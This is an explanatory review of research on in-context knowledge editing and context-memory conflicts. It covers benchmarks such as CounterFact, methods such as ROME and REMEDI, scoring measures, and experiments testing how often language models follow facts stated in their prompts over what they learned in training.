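# Do language models follow the facts in their prompts? Context reliability and in-context knowledge editing

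## What is in-context knowledge editing, and what does it require of a model?

In-context knowledge editing means changing what a language model says about a fact by adding text to its prompt. The method does not change the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, or require access to them. Anyone who can write a prompt can therefore use it, including people who can reach a model only through a company's interface.

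A user might tell a model that London Bridge is in Arizona (there is one in Lake Havasu City) and then ask it to complete the sentence "To cross the London Bridge, one should travel to". If the model follows the user's statement, it continues with "Arizona". But it may instead continue with "London", because its training texts very often mention the bridge and the city together. This example comes from *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* (Hernandez, Li and Andreas, 2023), which studies how to correct such errors inside the model.

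A language model can answer from two sources. Parametric knowledge is what the model learned in training and stores in its weights. Context is the text it receives when it is used: the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions), any documents, and the conversation so far. A context-memory conflict occurs when the context contradicts parametric knowledge. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) produced such conflicts by altering passages. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan rather than Germany in 1917. A model that reads this passage and still answers "Germany" is relying on parametric knowledge.

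Context integration is the process by which a fact stated in the context changes what the model goes on to say. It fails when the fact has no effect, which can happen even without a conflict between the prompt and what the model learned in training. In another example from Hernandez and colleagues, the prompt describes Anita's law office and the model goes on to call her a nurse, though it can't have learned anything about this particular Anita in training. Conflicts help researchers tell which source an answer came from. If the prompt had placed London Bridge in London, the answer "London" could have come from either the prompt or training.

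A GPT-style language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It writes by choosing one, appending it to the sequence and repeating the step. "Arizona" and "London" are two candidates, each with its own probability, and context integration must shift probability from one to the other.

Inside the model each token has a hidden representation, a long list of numbers that every layer revises by addition:

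new representation = old representation + attention term + feed-forward term

The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens. Several attention heads compute it in parallel, each with its own pattern of which tokens to draw on. The feed-forward term depends only on the token's own representation, so a sentence earlier in the prompt can reach the answer only through attention. Stored facts seem to enter largely through the feed-forward term. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) scrambled the name of a subject with noise, then restored single internal states one at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. At the last token of the name, feed-forward layers in the middle of the network mattered most.

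### What counts as an edit

Work on knowledge editing writes a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (London Bridge, location, London). An edit keeps the subject and the relation and replaces the object:

(London Bridge, location, London) → (London Bridge, location, Arizona)

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes modification, which replaces a fact the model has stored, from injection, which adds a fact the model lacks. The same sentence can do either, depending on what the model had stored beforehand. The effect of an injection also depends on the relation. A person has only one date of birth, so injecting it supplies a missing value, whereas a newly discovered sibling should be added to the known siblings without replacing any of them.

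An edit has to meet three demands, for which the literature has several sets of names.

| Term | Question after the edit | Answer wanted | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | Where is London Bridge? | Arizona | reliability, efficacy |
| Generality | In which state would a visitor find London Bridge? | Arizona | generalization, paraphrase consistency |
| Specificity | Where is Tower Bridge? | London | neighbourhood score, retention rate |

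Edit success is measured on the question the edit was about. Generality requires the new answer to appear when that question is reworded, and specificity requires answers about other facts to stay the same. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extends generality to questions whose answers logically depend on the edited fact, such as which state's governor could attend a ceremony on the bridge. Cohen and colleagues treat such consequences separately, as ripple effects. The distinction is useful because a model can pass a rewording test by repeating "Arizona", but answering the question about the governor requires a name that appears nowhere in the edit.

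Specificity is needed because a model that answered "Arizona" to everything would have perfect edit success and perfect generality, but would be useless. Meng and colleagues saw a similar result when they edited GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, by ordinary fine-tuning (further training, here on the new fact). The edited model rated the new object as more likely than the old one on every edited statement and on 96.6% of the rewordings. On prompts about neighbouring subjects, it still rated the correct object as more likely in only 10.3% of cases. They therefore combine the three scores in a harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply, in this case to 25.5.

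### Weights, prompts and retrieval

The main alternative to a prompt edit is weight editing, which changes a stored fact by altering the model's parameters. The best-known example is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng and colleagues based on their findings about feed-forward layers. ROME treats one matrix in a middle layer as a lookup table, in which a vector representing the subject (the key) retrieves a vector representing what the model has stored about it (the value). It first computes the key by averaging the model's activity at the last token of the subject's name over random opening texts. It then searches for a value that makes the model predict the new object, and adds a correction to the matrix so that the key returns this value while the rest of the table changes as little as possible. On GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the edit takes about two seconds. The change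 stays in the model, so later prompts don't have to include the new fact.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, who proposed an early in-context method called IKE, put the contrast into two expressions. Weight editing turns the model M into a changed model M′, and its test is

P_M′(y | x),

the probability that the changed model gives answer y to question x. A prompt edit keeps M, and its test is

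P_M(y | x, f, C),

where f is the new fact written out as a sentence and C is a set of worked demonstrations. A bare prompt edit leaves C out. The model is the same before and after, so whatever the edit achieves, it achieves through the added text.

That also describes retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and places them in the prompt. Researchers disagree about how the two are related. *Knowledge Editing through Chain-of-Thought* (2024) treats in-context editing as a specialized variant of RAG for small, precise and repeated updates. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) calls the two closely related. *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* (2026), a study of weight editing, classes editing methods that consult an external store when the model is used as RAG rather than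 genuine parameter editing.

That is a fair description of the mechanics, but Wang and colleagues draw a more useful distinction based on purpose. RAG supplies facts that the model is missing, while editing overrides a fact that the model has stored and must leave the neighbouring facts alone. The sentence about Arizona conflicts with an answer already in the weights, whereas a passage about an event after the end of training does not.

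Wang and colleagues also tested RAG-RL, a retriever trained for open-domain question answering, on knowledge editing. They used it to choose the prompt text for edits to Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. Edit success was 83%, against 96% for their own editing method, but the model kept only 8% of the neighbouring facts, against 60%. It often refused to answer, stating that the prompt did not settle the question. Because they did not retrain RAG-RL for editing, the results are weak evidence of how well a retriever could learn the task. Still, the gap is widest on specificity, meaning the preservation of neighbouring facts, which ordinary question answering does not train a retriever to protect.

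### CounterFact and the ways of scoring

Many of the scores in this field come from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records that Meng and colleagues built to test ROME. Each record starts from a true triple and swaps the object for another that occurs with the same relation, so that a city replaces a city. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It contains:

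- the prompt for the edit itself, an unfinished sentence about where the university has its headquarters;
- two rewordings of it, for generality;
- ten neighbourhood prompts, for specificity, about other organizations in Ankara such as the Turkish Red Crescent;
- several openings for free text, which show whether longer passages fit the new fact.

The neighbours are chosen to share the old object because an edit to Gazi University is more likely to affect another institution in Ankara than a random fact. An older benchmark, zsRE, tested specificity with random facts and detected hardly any damage.

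The new facts are also deliberately false, because an edit can succeed easily if the model already considers the new fact likely. CounterFact's false objects mostly start out with a lower probability than the true ones, but GPT-J ranks the false object above the true one in 16.3% of records before any edit. The unedited model scores 83.0% on the neighbourhood prompts. A specificity score of about 83 on GPT-J therefore means that the edit left performance on those prompts roughly unchanged, and the score should be compared with that baseline rather than with 100. Because the new facts are false, a high score shows that a model will state a falsehood after an edit. A developer who wants a model to resist misinformation may not entirely welcome that.

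Meng and colleagues use two definitions of edit success in the same paper. On CounterFact, an edit succeeds if the new object is more probable than the old one. On zsRE, the new object must be the most probable continuation of all, which is much closer to testing whether the model actually produces it. Suppose that after an edit the new object, "Glasgow", has a probability of 6%, the old one, "Ankara", has 4%, and some third word has 20%. The edit would count as a success by the CounterFact standard but not by the zsRE standard.

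Such cases could well occur on CounterFact. The unedited GPT-J prefers the true object in about 84% of records, but its average lead over the false one is only 7.2 percentage points, so a third word could easily be more probable than either. *See the Unseen* (2024) reports both measures for reworded prompts, calling them "success" and "accuracy". Its editing method, which alters weights, improved accuracy more because success was already high. Wang and colleagues also use both measures. They reward their system in training when the model's prediction matches the new object, but report edit success as the comparison between new and old. Comparing scores from different papers therefore requires checking which rule produced them.

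Studies of context-memory conflict usually count answers instead of comparing probabilities, using two measures. The context-following rate is the share of conflict cases in which the model gives the answer stated in the context. The memorization ratio, from Longpre and colleagues, is the number of original answers divided by the sum of original and substituted answers. They compute it only over questions the model answered correctly from the unaltered passage.

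Take ten such questions, each with an altered passage. The model gives the new answer to seven of them, the old answer to two, and to the last one something else altogether. Then

context-following rate = 7 / 10 = 70%

memorization ratio = 2 / (2 + 7) = 2/9, or about 22%

The two do not add up to 100% because the memorization ratio leaves out the stray answer. When there are many stray answers, the ratio can be very misleading. If a model gave one new answer, no old ones and nine others, its memorization ratio would be zero, which would suggest that it always followed the context, but its context-following rate would be 10%. Comparing two probabilities also hides stray answers. In the first example, this method would count the stray answer as either new or old, giving a score of 70% or 80% with no sign that the model had answered something else.

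A context-following rate depends on the experimental set-up as much as on the formula used to calculate it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), for instance, reports separate rates for a contradicting document that appears alone in the prompt and for one that arrives after the model has already given its own answer. A rate measured in one of these situations can't be used in place of the other.

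### What a prompt edit depends on

A prompt edit can work only to the extent that the model integrates its context. In terms of P_M(y | x, f, C), if adding f and C does not change the probabilities, no edit has taken place, however clearly the prompt states the new fact. The success rate of knowledge edits can therefore also serve as a measure of how faithfully a model follows its context, and *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?* (2024) uses it this way.

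Edit success and generality require the prompt to affect the answer strongly, but specificity requires that effect to be limited. The sentence about Arizona stays in the context for every later question, including those about Tower Bridge, so the model has to decide each time whether the question falls within the scope of the edit. Zheng and colleagues include this decision in their account of the task. In a weight edit such as ROME, a key computed from the subject's name largely determines which questions the edit affects.

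The old fact is still in the weights. If the sentence about Arizona is removed from the prompt, or has no effect, the model will again direct travellers to London.

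## How often did early pre-trained models ignore facts in the prompt?

In 2021, Longpre and colleagues measured how often question-answering systems repeated a memorized answer when the passage they were given contained a different one. Such a system pairs a retriever with a reader, a language model that answers the question from the retrieved passage. The researchers bypassed the retriever and gave the reader either the correct passage or an altered copy.

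The researchers used a program to alter the passages. It found questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organization or location, and replaced every mention of that answer in the passage with another answer of the same type from the same dataset. In one passage, the fashion designer Mary Quant replaces Saint Peter as guardian of the gates of heaven. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they arrived at the intended answer for 82% of the altered passages, compared with 91% of the originals, so some of the models' errors may be due to altered passages that no longer made sense.

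The main reader was T5, a Google model that composes its answer word by word. The researchers fine-tuned it on Natural Questions, a large set of questions that people had typed into Google, with one retrieved passage per question. Its parametric knowledge therefore included the answers from this fine-tuning as well as what it had learned in pre-training. The memorization ratio varied greatly with the questions:

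| Questions | Memorization ratio | After training on altered passages as well |
|---|---|---|
| From the fine-tuning data | 29.5% | 2.6% |
| New, but with answers that occur in the fine-tuning data | 27.1% | 1.9% |
| New, with answers that do not occur there | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| From NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles | 9.3% | 0.6% |

The reader fell back on memory mostly where fine-tuning had taught it the answer. Even so, it rarely gave the substituted answer more than half the time, and many of its answers matched neither version. Of 40 such answers that the researchers examined, 19 appeared nowhere in the passage. One altered passage stated that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", and the reader answered "the oiled bird". (The correct translation is "the crazy chicken".)

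Training data also mattered. A T5 reader fine-tuned on NewsQA gave the original answer in up to 75% of cases, while the reader fine-tuned on Natural Questions did so in at most 20%.

### Model size and retriever quality

Larger models relied more on memory. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of T5, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. On questions whose answers occurred in the fine-tuning data, the memorization ratio rose from below 15% for the smallest model to at least 50% for the largest, and showed no sign of levelling off. On questions with unfamiliar answers, the ratio also rose for the largest models.

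To test the effect of the retriever, the researchers trained readers on lower-ranked search results instead of the best one. The less often the training passages contained the answer, the higher the memorization ratio. Training on passages that always contained the answer kept the ratio low. We would expect this if the reader learns during training how useful its passages are, since when a passage doesn't contain the answer, the reader can get the question right only by memorizing the answer.

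The researchers also tested a version of RoBERTa, a model from Facebook, that can answer only by selecting words from the passage. Its memorization ratio was negligible, but it still selected the wrong words in at least 15% of the altered passages, and in 27% of those from NewsQA, even though it had answered all of these questions correctly from the original passages.

As a remedy, Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training data, increasing its size by about a quarter. The memorization ratio fell nearly to zero, as the last column of the table shows. On unaltered passages, accuracy rose from 32.9% to 40.0% for questions with unfamiliar answers and from 21.4% to 25.8% for NewsQA, but fell from 70.9% to 64.9% on the fine-tuning questions. Much of the reliance on memory therefore came from training and could be removed by training differently.

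Ignoring the passage was sometimes reasonable. When the program replaced a date or number with a name, which usually produced nonsense, the reader still gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions close to its training data.

One test involved no conflict. The researchers replaced the answer with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter", and accepted either name as correct. The reader still gave a different answer at least 15% of the time. About 40% of the mismatched answers they examined were other correct names for the entity, which the strict scoring rule had rejected, but the rest were errors.

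### Failures without a conflict

In 2023, Hernandez and colleagues more directly tested the case where the prompt doesn't conflict with what the model learned in training. They used GPT-J, which had only been pre-trained, with no fine-tuning on question answering. From each biography in Bias in Bios, a collection of about 397,000 short professional biographies from the internet, they took one sentence, reduced the person's name to a first name, and added an unfinished sentence such as "Emily has the occupation of". They counted the answer as correct if GPT-J gave the true occupation the highest probability out of 28 occupations.

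GPT-J got the occupation right 55% of the time with the biographical sentence in the prompt and 5% of the time without it, which is close to the 3.6% expected from guessing among 28 options. The sentence had a large effect, but GPT-J still got the occupation wrong in nearly half of the cases.

A conflict with stored facts can't fully explain these errors, because GPT-J had no stored fact about a person identified only as Emily. At most, it had general associations. Bias in Bios was originally compiled to study gender bias, and a woman's first name might well make "nurse" more likely regardless of the rest of the sentence. But such an association is much weaker than a memorized fact, so a clear statement about the person should outweigh it.

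The 45% error rate overstates how often GPT-J ignored the sentence. Hernandez and colleagues used the second sentence of each biography because the first often names the occupation outright, so the model usually had to infer the answer. Emily's sentence describes her work on childhood injuries and the reconstruction of legs, and GPT-J called her a physical therapist. She is a surgeon, but the mistake clearly draws on the sentence. Anita's case is stranger. Her prompt mentioned her law office, yet GPT-J called her a licensed practical nurse and then added that she had been practising law for over 30 years. The information in the prompt affected the later text but not the occupation GPT-J gave.

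In a related experiment, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, gave GPT-J whole biographies, including the opening sentence that mentions the occupation, which removed most of the need for inference. GPT-J's accuracy was 72.8%, while LLaMA-7B, a somewhat newer model from Meta, reached 87.4%. Some of the errors were not failures of context integration, because the longer text contained more potential distractions and some people fit two of the labels. Still, having to infer the occupation was evidently not the only difficulty.

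### How REMEDI changes a representation

Hernandez and colleagues wanted to know whether they could correct such errors inside the model. Their method, REMEDI (short for "representation mediation"), adds a fact to the model's hidden representation of a person or thing. Take the prompt "John went to work at" and the attribute "plays the oboe", which should make "the concert hall" a likely continuation. The edit has four steps:

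1. Run the language model on a text that states the attribute, and average the hidden representations of the attribute's tokens. The result is a vector, h_attr.
2. Run the model on the prompt and take the hidden representation of the last token of the name "John" at one chosen layer. This is h_entity.
3. Compute a new representation, z = h_entity + W h_attr + b.
4. Put z in the place of h_entity and let the remaining layers run as usual.

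The matrix W and the vector b turn a phrase's representation into a change that gives an entity the corresponding attribute. REMEDI learns W and b from 5,000 examples and reuses them for every edit, while the language model's own weights stay fixed.

Training minimizes the sum of three terms:

L = L_tgt + λ₁ L_prior + λ₂ L_KL

The target term, L_tgt = −log p(new answer), falls as the edited model gives the new answer more probability. The prior term, L_prior = log p(old answer), falls as the old answer becomes less likely. The third term, L_KL, adds up how much the edit changes the model's predictions for the tokens between the name and the answer. Each change is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Without this term, the editor could succeed by making the model produce "the concert hall" everywhere. The constants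 λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of L_prior and L_KL, respectively. For the occupation test, λ₁ was zero because there was no old answer to suppress.

In that test they computed h_attr from the same biographical sentence that was already in the prompt, so the edit gave GPT-J no new information about the person. Accuracy still rose from 55% to 71%. When they removed the sentence from the prompt and kept the edit, accuracy was 66%, higher than with the sentence alone. The sentence evidently contained information that GPT-J often failed to use when the sentence was only in the prompt. But part of the gain may come from the editor's training on 5,000 biographies with their correct labels, from which it could have learned which kinds of sentence go with which of the 28 occupations.

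### New facts against stored ones

Hernandez and colleagues then tested real conflicts with CounterFact, the dataset of false facts about well-known subjects. For the baseline, they put a sentence stating the false fact before the prompt. For REMEDI, they left this sentence out and edited the model's representation of the subject instead.

By CounterFact's rule, which compares only the old and new objects, the sentence in the prompt succeeded in 80.2% of cases and REMEDI in 98.2%. The researchers repeated both tests with an older and a newer model:

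| Model | Occupation, sentence in prompt | Occupation, sentence and REMEDI | New fact in prompt | New fact through REMEDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 8% | 8% | 84% | 97% |
| GPT-J | 55% | 71% | 80% | 98% |
| Llama-2-13b | 71% | 72% | 84% | 98% |

Model size greatly affected accuracy on the occupation test but had almost no effect on how often models followed a new fact in the prompt. GPT-2 XL is the clearest example of a model failing to use information it was given. It identified only 8% of occupations when the prompt included the biographical sentence, but 27% when REMEDI supplied the same information instead of the sentence.

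Before any edit, GPT-J preferred the false object in roughly 16% of CounterFact records, so the added sentence, which raised this to 80.2%, changed most answers. The researchers also tested GPT-J on facts it could have learned in training, by replacing the subject of the prompt with one for which the new object is true. When the new location was London, for example, Harrods replaced the Versace headquarters. GPT-J then preferred that object in 79.9% of cases, so a false fact in the prompt determined the answer about as often as a true fact from training did. The remaining 20% therefore can't all be cases in which a stored fact overrode the prompt, and REMEDI's 98.2% is well above the model's normal performance.

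The rate also depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues stated both facts, introducing the old one with "Previously" and the new one with "currently", and GPT-J preferred the new object only 42.1% of the time. Other studies report success rates above 80.2% when the new fact is placed before the prompt, and differences in wording may partly explain the gap.

REMEDI had a higher success rate, but its edits preserved less of an entity's other traits. Hernandez and colleagues measured this with an essence score, which compares the vocabulary of the model's continuations of "[Entity] is" before and after an edit. The score was 40.5 for the sentence in the prompt, 24.8 for REMEDI, and 7.5 for replacing the entity with a different one. When they told GPT-J in the prompt that Leonhard Euler's field was opera, it still described him as a mathematician. After the REMEDI edit,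 it described an opera composer born in Venice. An Italian birthplace fits an opera composer, but Euler was Swiss. Some edits caused larger errors. After REMEDI changed the origin of Wiener schnitzel to Japan, the model described it as an anime series.

Both methods scored 100% on specificity, but we can infer little from this about a fact that stays in the prompt. REMEDI changes one entity's representation only when it is used, so prompts about other entities are unaffected. The prompt method's perfect score suggests that the added sentence was also left out of those prompts.

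They also tested ordinary nouns. Given the sentence "An olive is made of metal", a model should assign a higher probability to olives being shiny. Across 5,000 such cases, adding the sentence raised the probability of related features by an average of 0.4 percentage points, compared with 7.1 for REMEDI. The probability of unrelated features hardly changed with either method. REMEDI had an advantage because the researchers had trained it on pairs of features that tend to occur together. But the small effect of the sentence shows that a model can be given a fact and barely change the probability of what should follow from it.

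### Predicting when the model will ignore the prompt

If REMEDI can write a fact into a representation, the same vectors might reveal whether a fact is already there. To find out, Hernandez and colleagues computed the change that REMEDI would make for a given attribute, leaving out the entity:

d = W h_attr + b

They calculated one such vector for the new fact (London Bridge is in Arizona) and one for the old fact (it is in London). They then took the dot product of each with the model's unedited representation of London Bridge. The dot product is larger the more closely two vectors align. If it was larger for the old fact, they predicted that the model would fail to use the new one, even though the prompt stated it.

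They scored these predictions with F1 and the phi coefficient. F1 combines the share of predicted failures that were real with the share of real failures that the method predicted. The phi coefficient measures the correlation between prediction and outcome, from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

| Method | F1 | Phi |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged representation of the attribute | .34 | .08 |
| Earlier fact probe | .38 | .18 |
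| REMEDI | .42 | .24 |
| Classifier trained on the model's errors | .94 | .93 |

The earlier fact probe follows *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), which tested whether a model's representations contain the state of affairs a text describes, such as whether a chest is empty. REMEDI did better than this probe, but its predictions were weak. Phi is a better guide than F1 here, because F1 depends on how common failures are. If about a fifth of the prompts fail, as in the editing test, a method that always predicts failure has an F1 of about .33. On a copy of GPT-J with random weights, REMEDI had an F1 of .51 but a phi of only .04.

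Unlike REMEDI, the classifier used examples labelled as successes or failures. Its score shows that failures were highly predictable, although REMEDI predicted them only weakly. REMEDI's predictions were even weaker on other models, with a phi of .07 for Llama-2-13b and .01 for GPT-2 XL. The method also requires the user to know both the right answer and a plausible wrong one in advance, which limits its value as a warning system.

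Hernandez and colleagues had trained REMEDI only on prompts without added context, yet its vectors still aligned to some degree with facts from the prompt. They took this to suggest that models represent facts from training and facts from context in partly the same way. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) later found in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that similar probes for the truth of a sentence respond to preceding sentences, but often also to sentences that should make no difference.

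### GPT-4 and later models

Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that most of their example prompts "work out of the box" in GPT-4, without REMEDI. They add that the best models still fail in the same ways, but on more complex prompts. They give no success rate for GPT-4, and they support the second claim by citing a published collection of ChatGPT's mistakes rather than measurements of their own.

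The concession means that no one should apply the 55% and 80.2% figures to later models. It also suggests that language models do not inherently fail on such short prompts. It does not show why GPT-4 did better, because GPT-4 was much larger than GPT-J and OpenAI had also trained it to follow instructions. Size alone is a doubtful explanation, since larger models did better on the occupation test but were little better at using new facts in the prompt, and larger T5 models relied more on memory.

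Some later models still handle simple prompts poorly, despite GPT-4's success. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used the prompt formats of Zhang and colleagues to test Qwen3 and Gemma 3, two families of open models that Alibaba and Google released in 2025. When the prompt stated both the old fact and the new one, the pre-trained versions with 4 to 14 billion parameters, without assistance, preferred the new fact in only 38% to 55% of cases. GPT-J had scored 42%. Within each family, the larger models did worse. *PRISM-Δ* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found rates of 55% to 68% in versions with further training on instructions.

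These prompts name both objects, so a wrong answer may come from confusing two statements in the prompt rather than from relying on training. On the biographies, which avoid that problem, the pre-trained models were right 76% to 91% of the time, better than GPT-J's 73%. But some of the remaining errors occurred even though the text clearly stated the answer. One biography begins by calling its subject, Tania, an Illinois poet, yet Qwen3-4B ranked "journalist" as her most likely occupation.

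## When do current models follow a document that contradicts their training?

Studies of this question seem to contradict each other. When Longpre and colleagues swapped one name for another in a passage, their question-answering systems often still gave the memorized answer. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave chat models fluent passages supporting a false answer, and the models usually adopted it.

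Xie and colleagues took many of their questions from PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions built from the public database Wikidata. They asked each model a question and had it write background text supporting its answer. They then picked a different answer of the same type and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting that one. In one passage, ChatGPT wrote that Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France, is home to the royal palace and is listed as the capital on the government's website. The researchers discarded questions on which a model changed its answer after reading its own background text, because the model had no firm answer for a passage to contradict.

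For comparison, they also swapped names in the background texts, as Longpre and colleagues had done. Given sentences such as "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." The rest of the sentence points to Washington, so the altered text contains evidence for both answers. A passage that ChatGPT writes from scratch has no traces of the old answer. Both tests used the same models and questions, so this is good evidence that fluency matters.

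The size of the difference is less certain. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* reports that the models of Longpre and colleagues ignored the document about 47% of the time, while those of Xie and colleagues followed it about 96% of the time. But *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) gives Longpre's result as 17% original answers and 47% substituted ones, so the 47% is probably how often the models followed the document. The 96% matches ChatGPT's memorization ratio of 3.7% when it read two fluent passages that both contradicted it. The ratio was 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for Google's PaLM 2. Xie and colleagues also instructed the models to answer from the evidence, which must have made them more likely to follow it.

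### One document, a previous answer, or an instruction

In *Three Regimes*, the independent researcher Pruthvinath Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier experiments studied three different situations (the "regimes" of the title) and that a different factor matters most in each:

- A single document contradicts the model's training, and nothing else in the prompt brings up the trained answer. The quality of the document matters most.
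- The document competes with the trained answer, for instance because the model has just given that answer. What matters most is how well the model learned the fact.
- The task determines which source should win. The instruction then matters more than anything else.

To test this account, Jeripity Venkata put 450 PopQA questions to five models in 2026. For each question, a program drew a false answer of the same type from Wikidata and stated it in one sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." (Gus Trikonis directed that film.) The models first answered the bare questions. They then answered them again under three conditions:

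- **Sentence alone:** the prompt gives the false sentence and then the question.
- **Reminder:** a single message begins with "You said" and the model's earlier answer, then gives the sentence and the question.
- **Own answer:** the conversation already contains the question and the model's answer, in the model's own turn. The next message begins "New source disagrees", gives the sentence and repeats the question.

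These tests took 8,970 calls to the models. Another 1,000 calls tested two instructions on 100 of the questions. One told the model to use only the document, and the other told it to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

| Model | Sentence alone | Reminder | Own answer | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
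| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

When told to use only the document, all five models followed it in every case. This instruction made a difference of 29 to 94 percentage points, more than any other change in the study. Gemini almost always switched to the false answer, even after giving its own, but rarely did so when told to use its own knowledge. An instruction can therefore override its default of following the prompt.

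The effect of a previous answer is harder to interpret. Claude and GPT-5.5 gave the false answer about 14 points less often after answering the question themselves, and Jeripity Venkata attributes this to competition from the trained answer. But the prompt for that condition also included a phrase about a new source disagreeing, which was absent when the models saw the sentence alone. Some of the drop may come from this phrase, because it presents the sentence as one side of a dispute. Testing the same conversation without the phrase would separate the two effects.

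DeepSeek chose the new answer in 53.4% of cases, more than twice as often as it kept its original answer (about 21%). In the other 25.5%, it gave neither answer, often because it hedged.

*Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?* (Earp, 2026) describes a case from ordinary use. In January 2026, Earp asked ChatGPT 5.2 why María Corina Machado, the Venezuelan opposition leader, had received the Nobel Prize. ChatGPT replied that she had not, but that she had won the European Parliament's Sakharov Prize in 2024. Earp then pasted in a passage from *The New York Times* that mentioned her Nobel Peace Prize. ChatGPT called the passage "factually wrong" and recommended a correction.

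Machado did win the Nobel Peace Prize in 2025, and Earp thinks the model refused to accept this partly because the award was so recent. She had also won the Sakharov Prize, so the newspaper passage didn't contradict what the model had learned about her, but the model treated the two prizes as incompatible. As in Jeripity Venkata's test, the model was given the document after it had already taken a position. One exchange can't show how common such refusals are, but it does show that a model that usually follows its context may not do so in a particular conversation.

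### Why well-known facts are harder to override

Jeripity Venkata sorted the questions into three equal groups by their subjects' monthly Wikipedia page views, a rough measure of how often each subject appeared in a model's training data. The next table compares the least and most viewed groups.

| Model | Alone, obscure | Alone, well-known | Own answer, obscure | Own answer, well-known | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
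| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | −0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | −0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | −0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | −0.38 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | −0.45 |

For most models, popularity hardly mattered when the sentence appeared alone, but mattered a great deal once the model had given its own answer. The last column comes from a logistic regression on that second condition:

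log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β log(views + 1)

Here p is the probability that the model switches to the false answer, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of switching. Each one-unit increase in log(views + 1), or about a 2.7-fold increase in page views, multiplies the odds by e^β, which is a reduction of 31% to 40% across the five models. With Claude's coefficient, a tenfold increase in views multiplies the odds by about 0.41. If Claude switches 95% of the time for one subject, we would expect it to switch about 89% of the time for a subject with ten times as many views, and about 76% of the time for one with a hundred times as many.

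Gemini has the largest coefficient but also by far the least certain, because it rarely kept its own answer. When Jeripity Venkata counted hedged replies as a separate outcome, Gemini's popularity effect was no longer statistically significant.

A further regression added the number of times people had edited each subject's Wikidata entry, as a measure of whether its facts are stable. This had no detectable effect (β = 0.02, p = 0.89). The coefficient for popularity was −0.92, about twice as large as before, probably because this regression used logarithms to base 10. On the earlier scale it would be about −0.40. Marjanović and colleagues had found in 2024 that stability was a better predictor than popularity, but their questions included changing and disputed facts, unlike the director of a film, which stays the same however often people edit the film's entry.

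Page views are only a stand-in for what a model saw in training. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, could check the training data directly, because they used Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public collection of texts. They also replaced the count of old and new answers with two scores based on the model's probabilities. The persuasion score measures how much a context c changes the answers to a question q about a particular entity:

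ψ(c, q) = Σ_a p(a | c, q) log [p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)]

The sum runs over all possible answers a, and p(a | q) is the probability of answer a, averaged over all the contexts in the test. Suppose a model on average gives London a 90% probability of being the location of London Bridge and Arizona 10%. If one sentence changes these to 20% and 80%, its persuasion score is 0.8 log 8 + 0.2 log(2/9), or about 1.36. A score of zero means the context made no difference.

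The susceptibility score is the average persuasion score over all contexts, weighted by how likely each context is:

χ(q) = Σ_c p(c) ψ(c, q)

It measures how easily context in general can change the answers about an entity. Neither score records the direction of the change. A sentence that raised the probability of London from 90% to 99% would also have a positive persuasion score, so the scores complement the context-following rate but can't replace it.

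Du and colleagues calculated both scores for 122 kinds of fact, using 50 real and 50 invented entities for each. In the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, susceptibility was significantly lower for real entities than for invented ones in 73 kinds of fact with open questions and 61 with yes-or-no questions. Susceptibility also fell as the entity and its answer appeared together more often in the training data, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Well-known entities rarely had high susceptibility, while obscure ones ranged from low to high.

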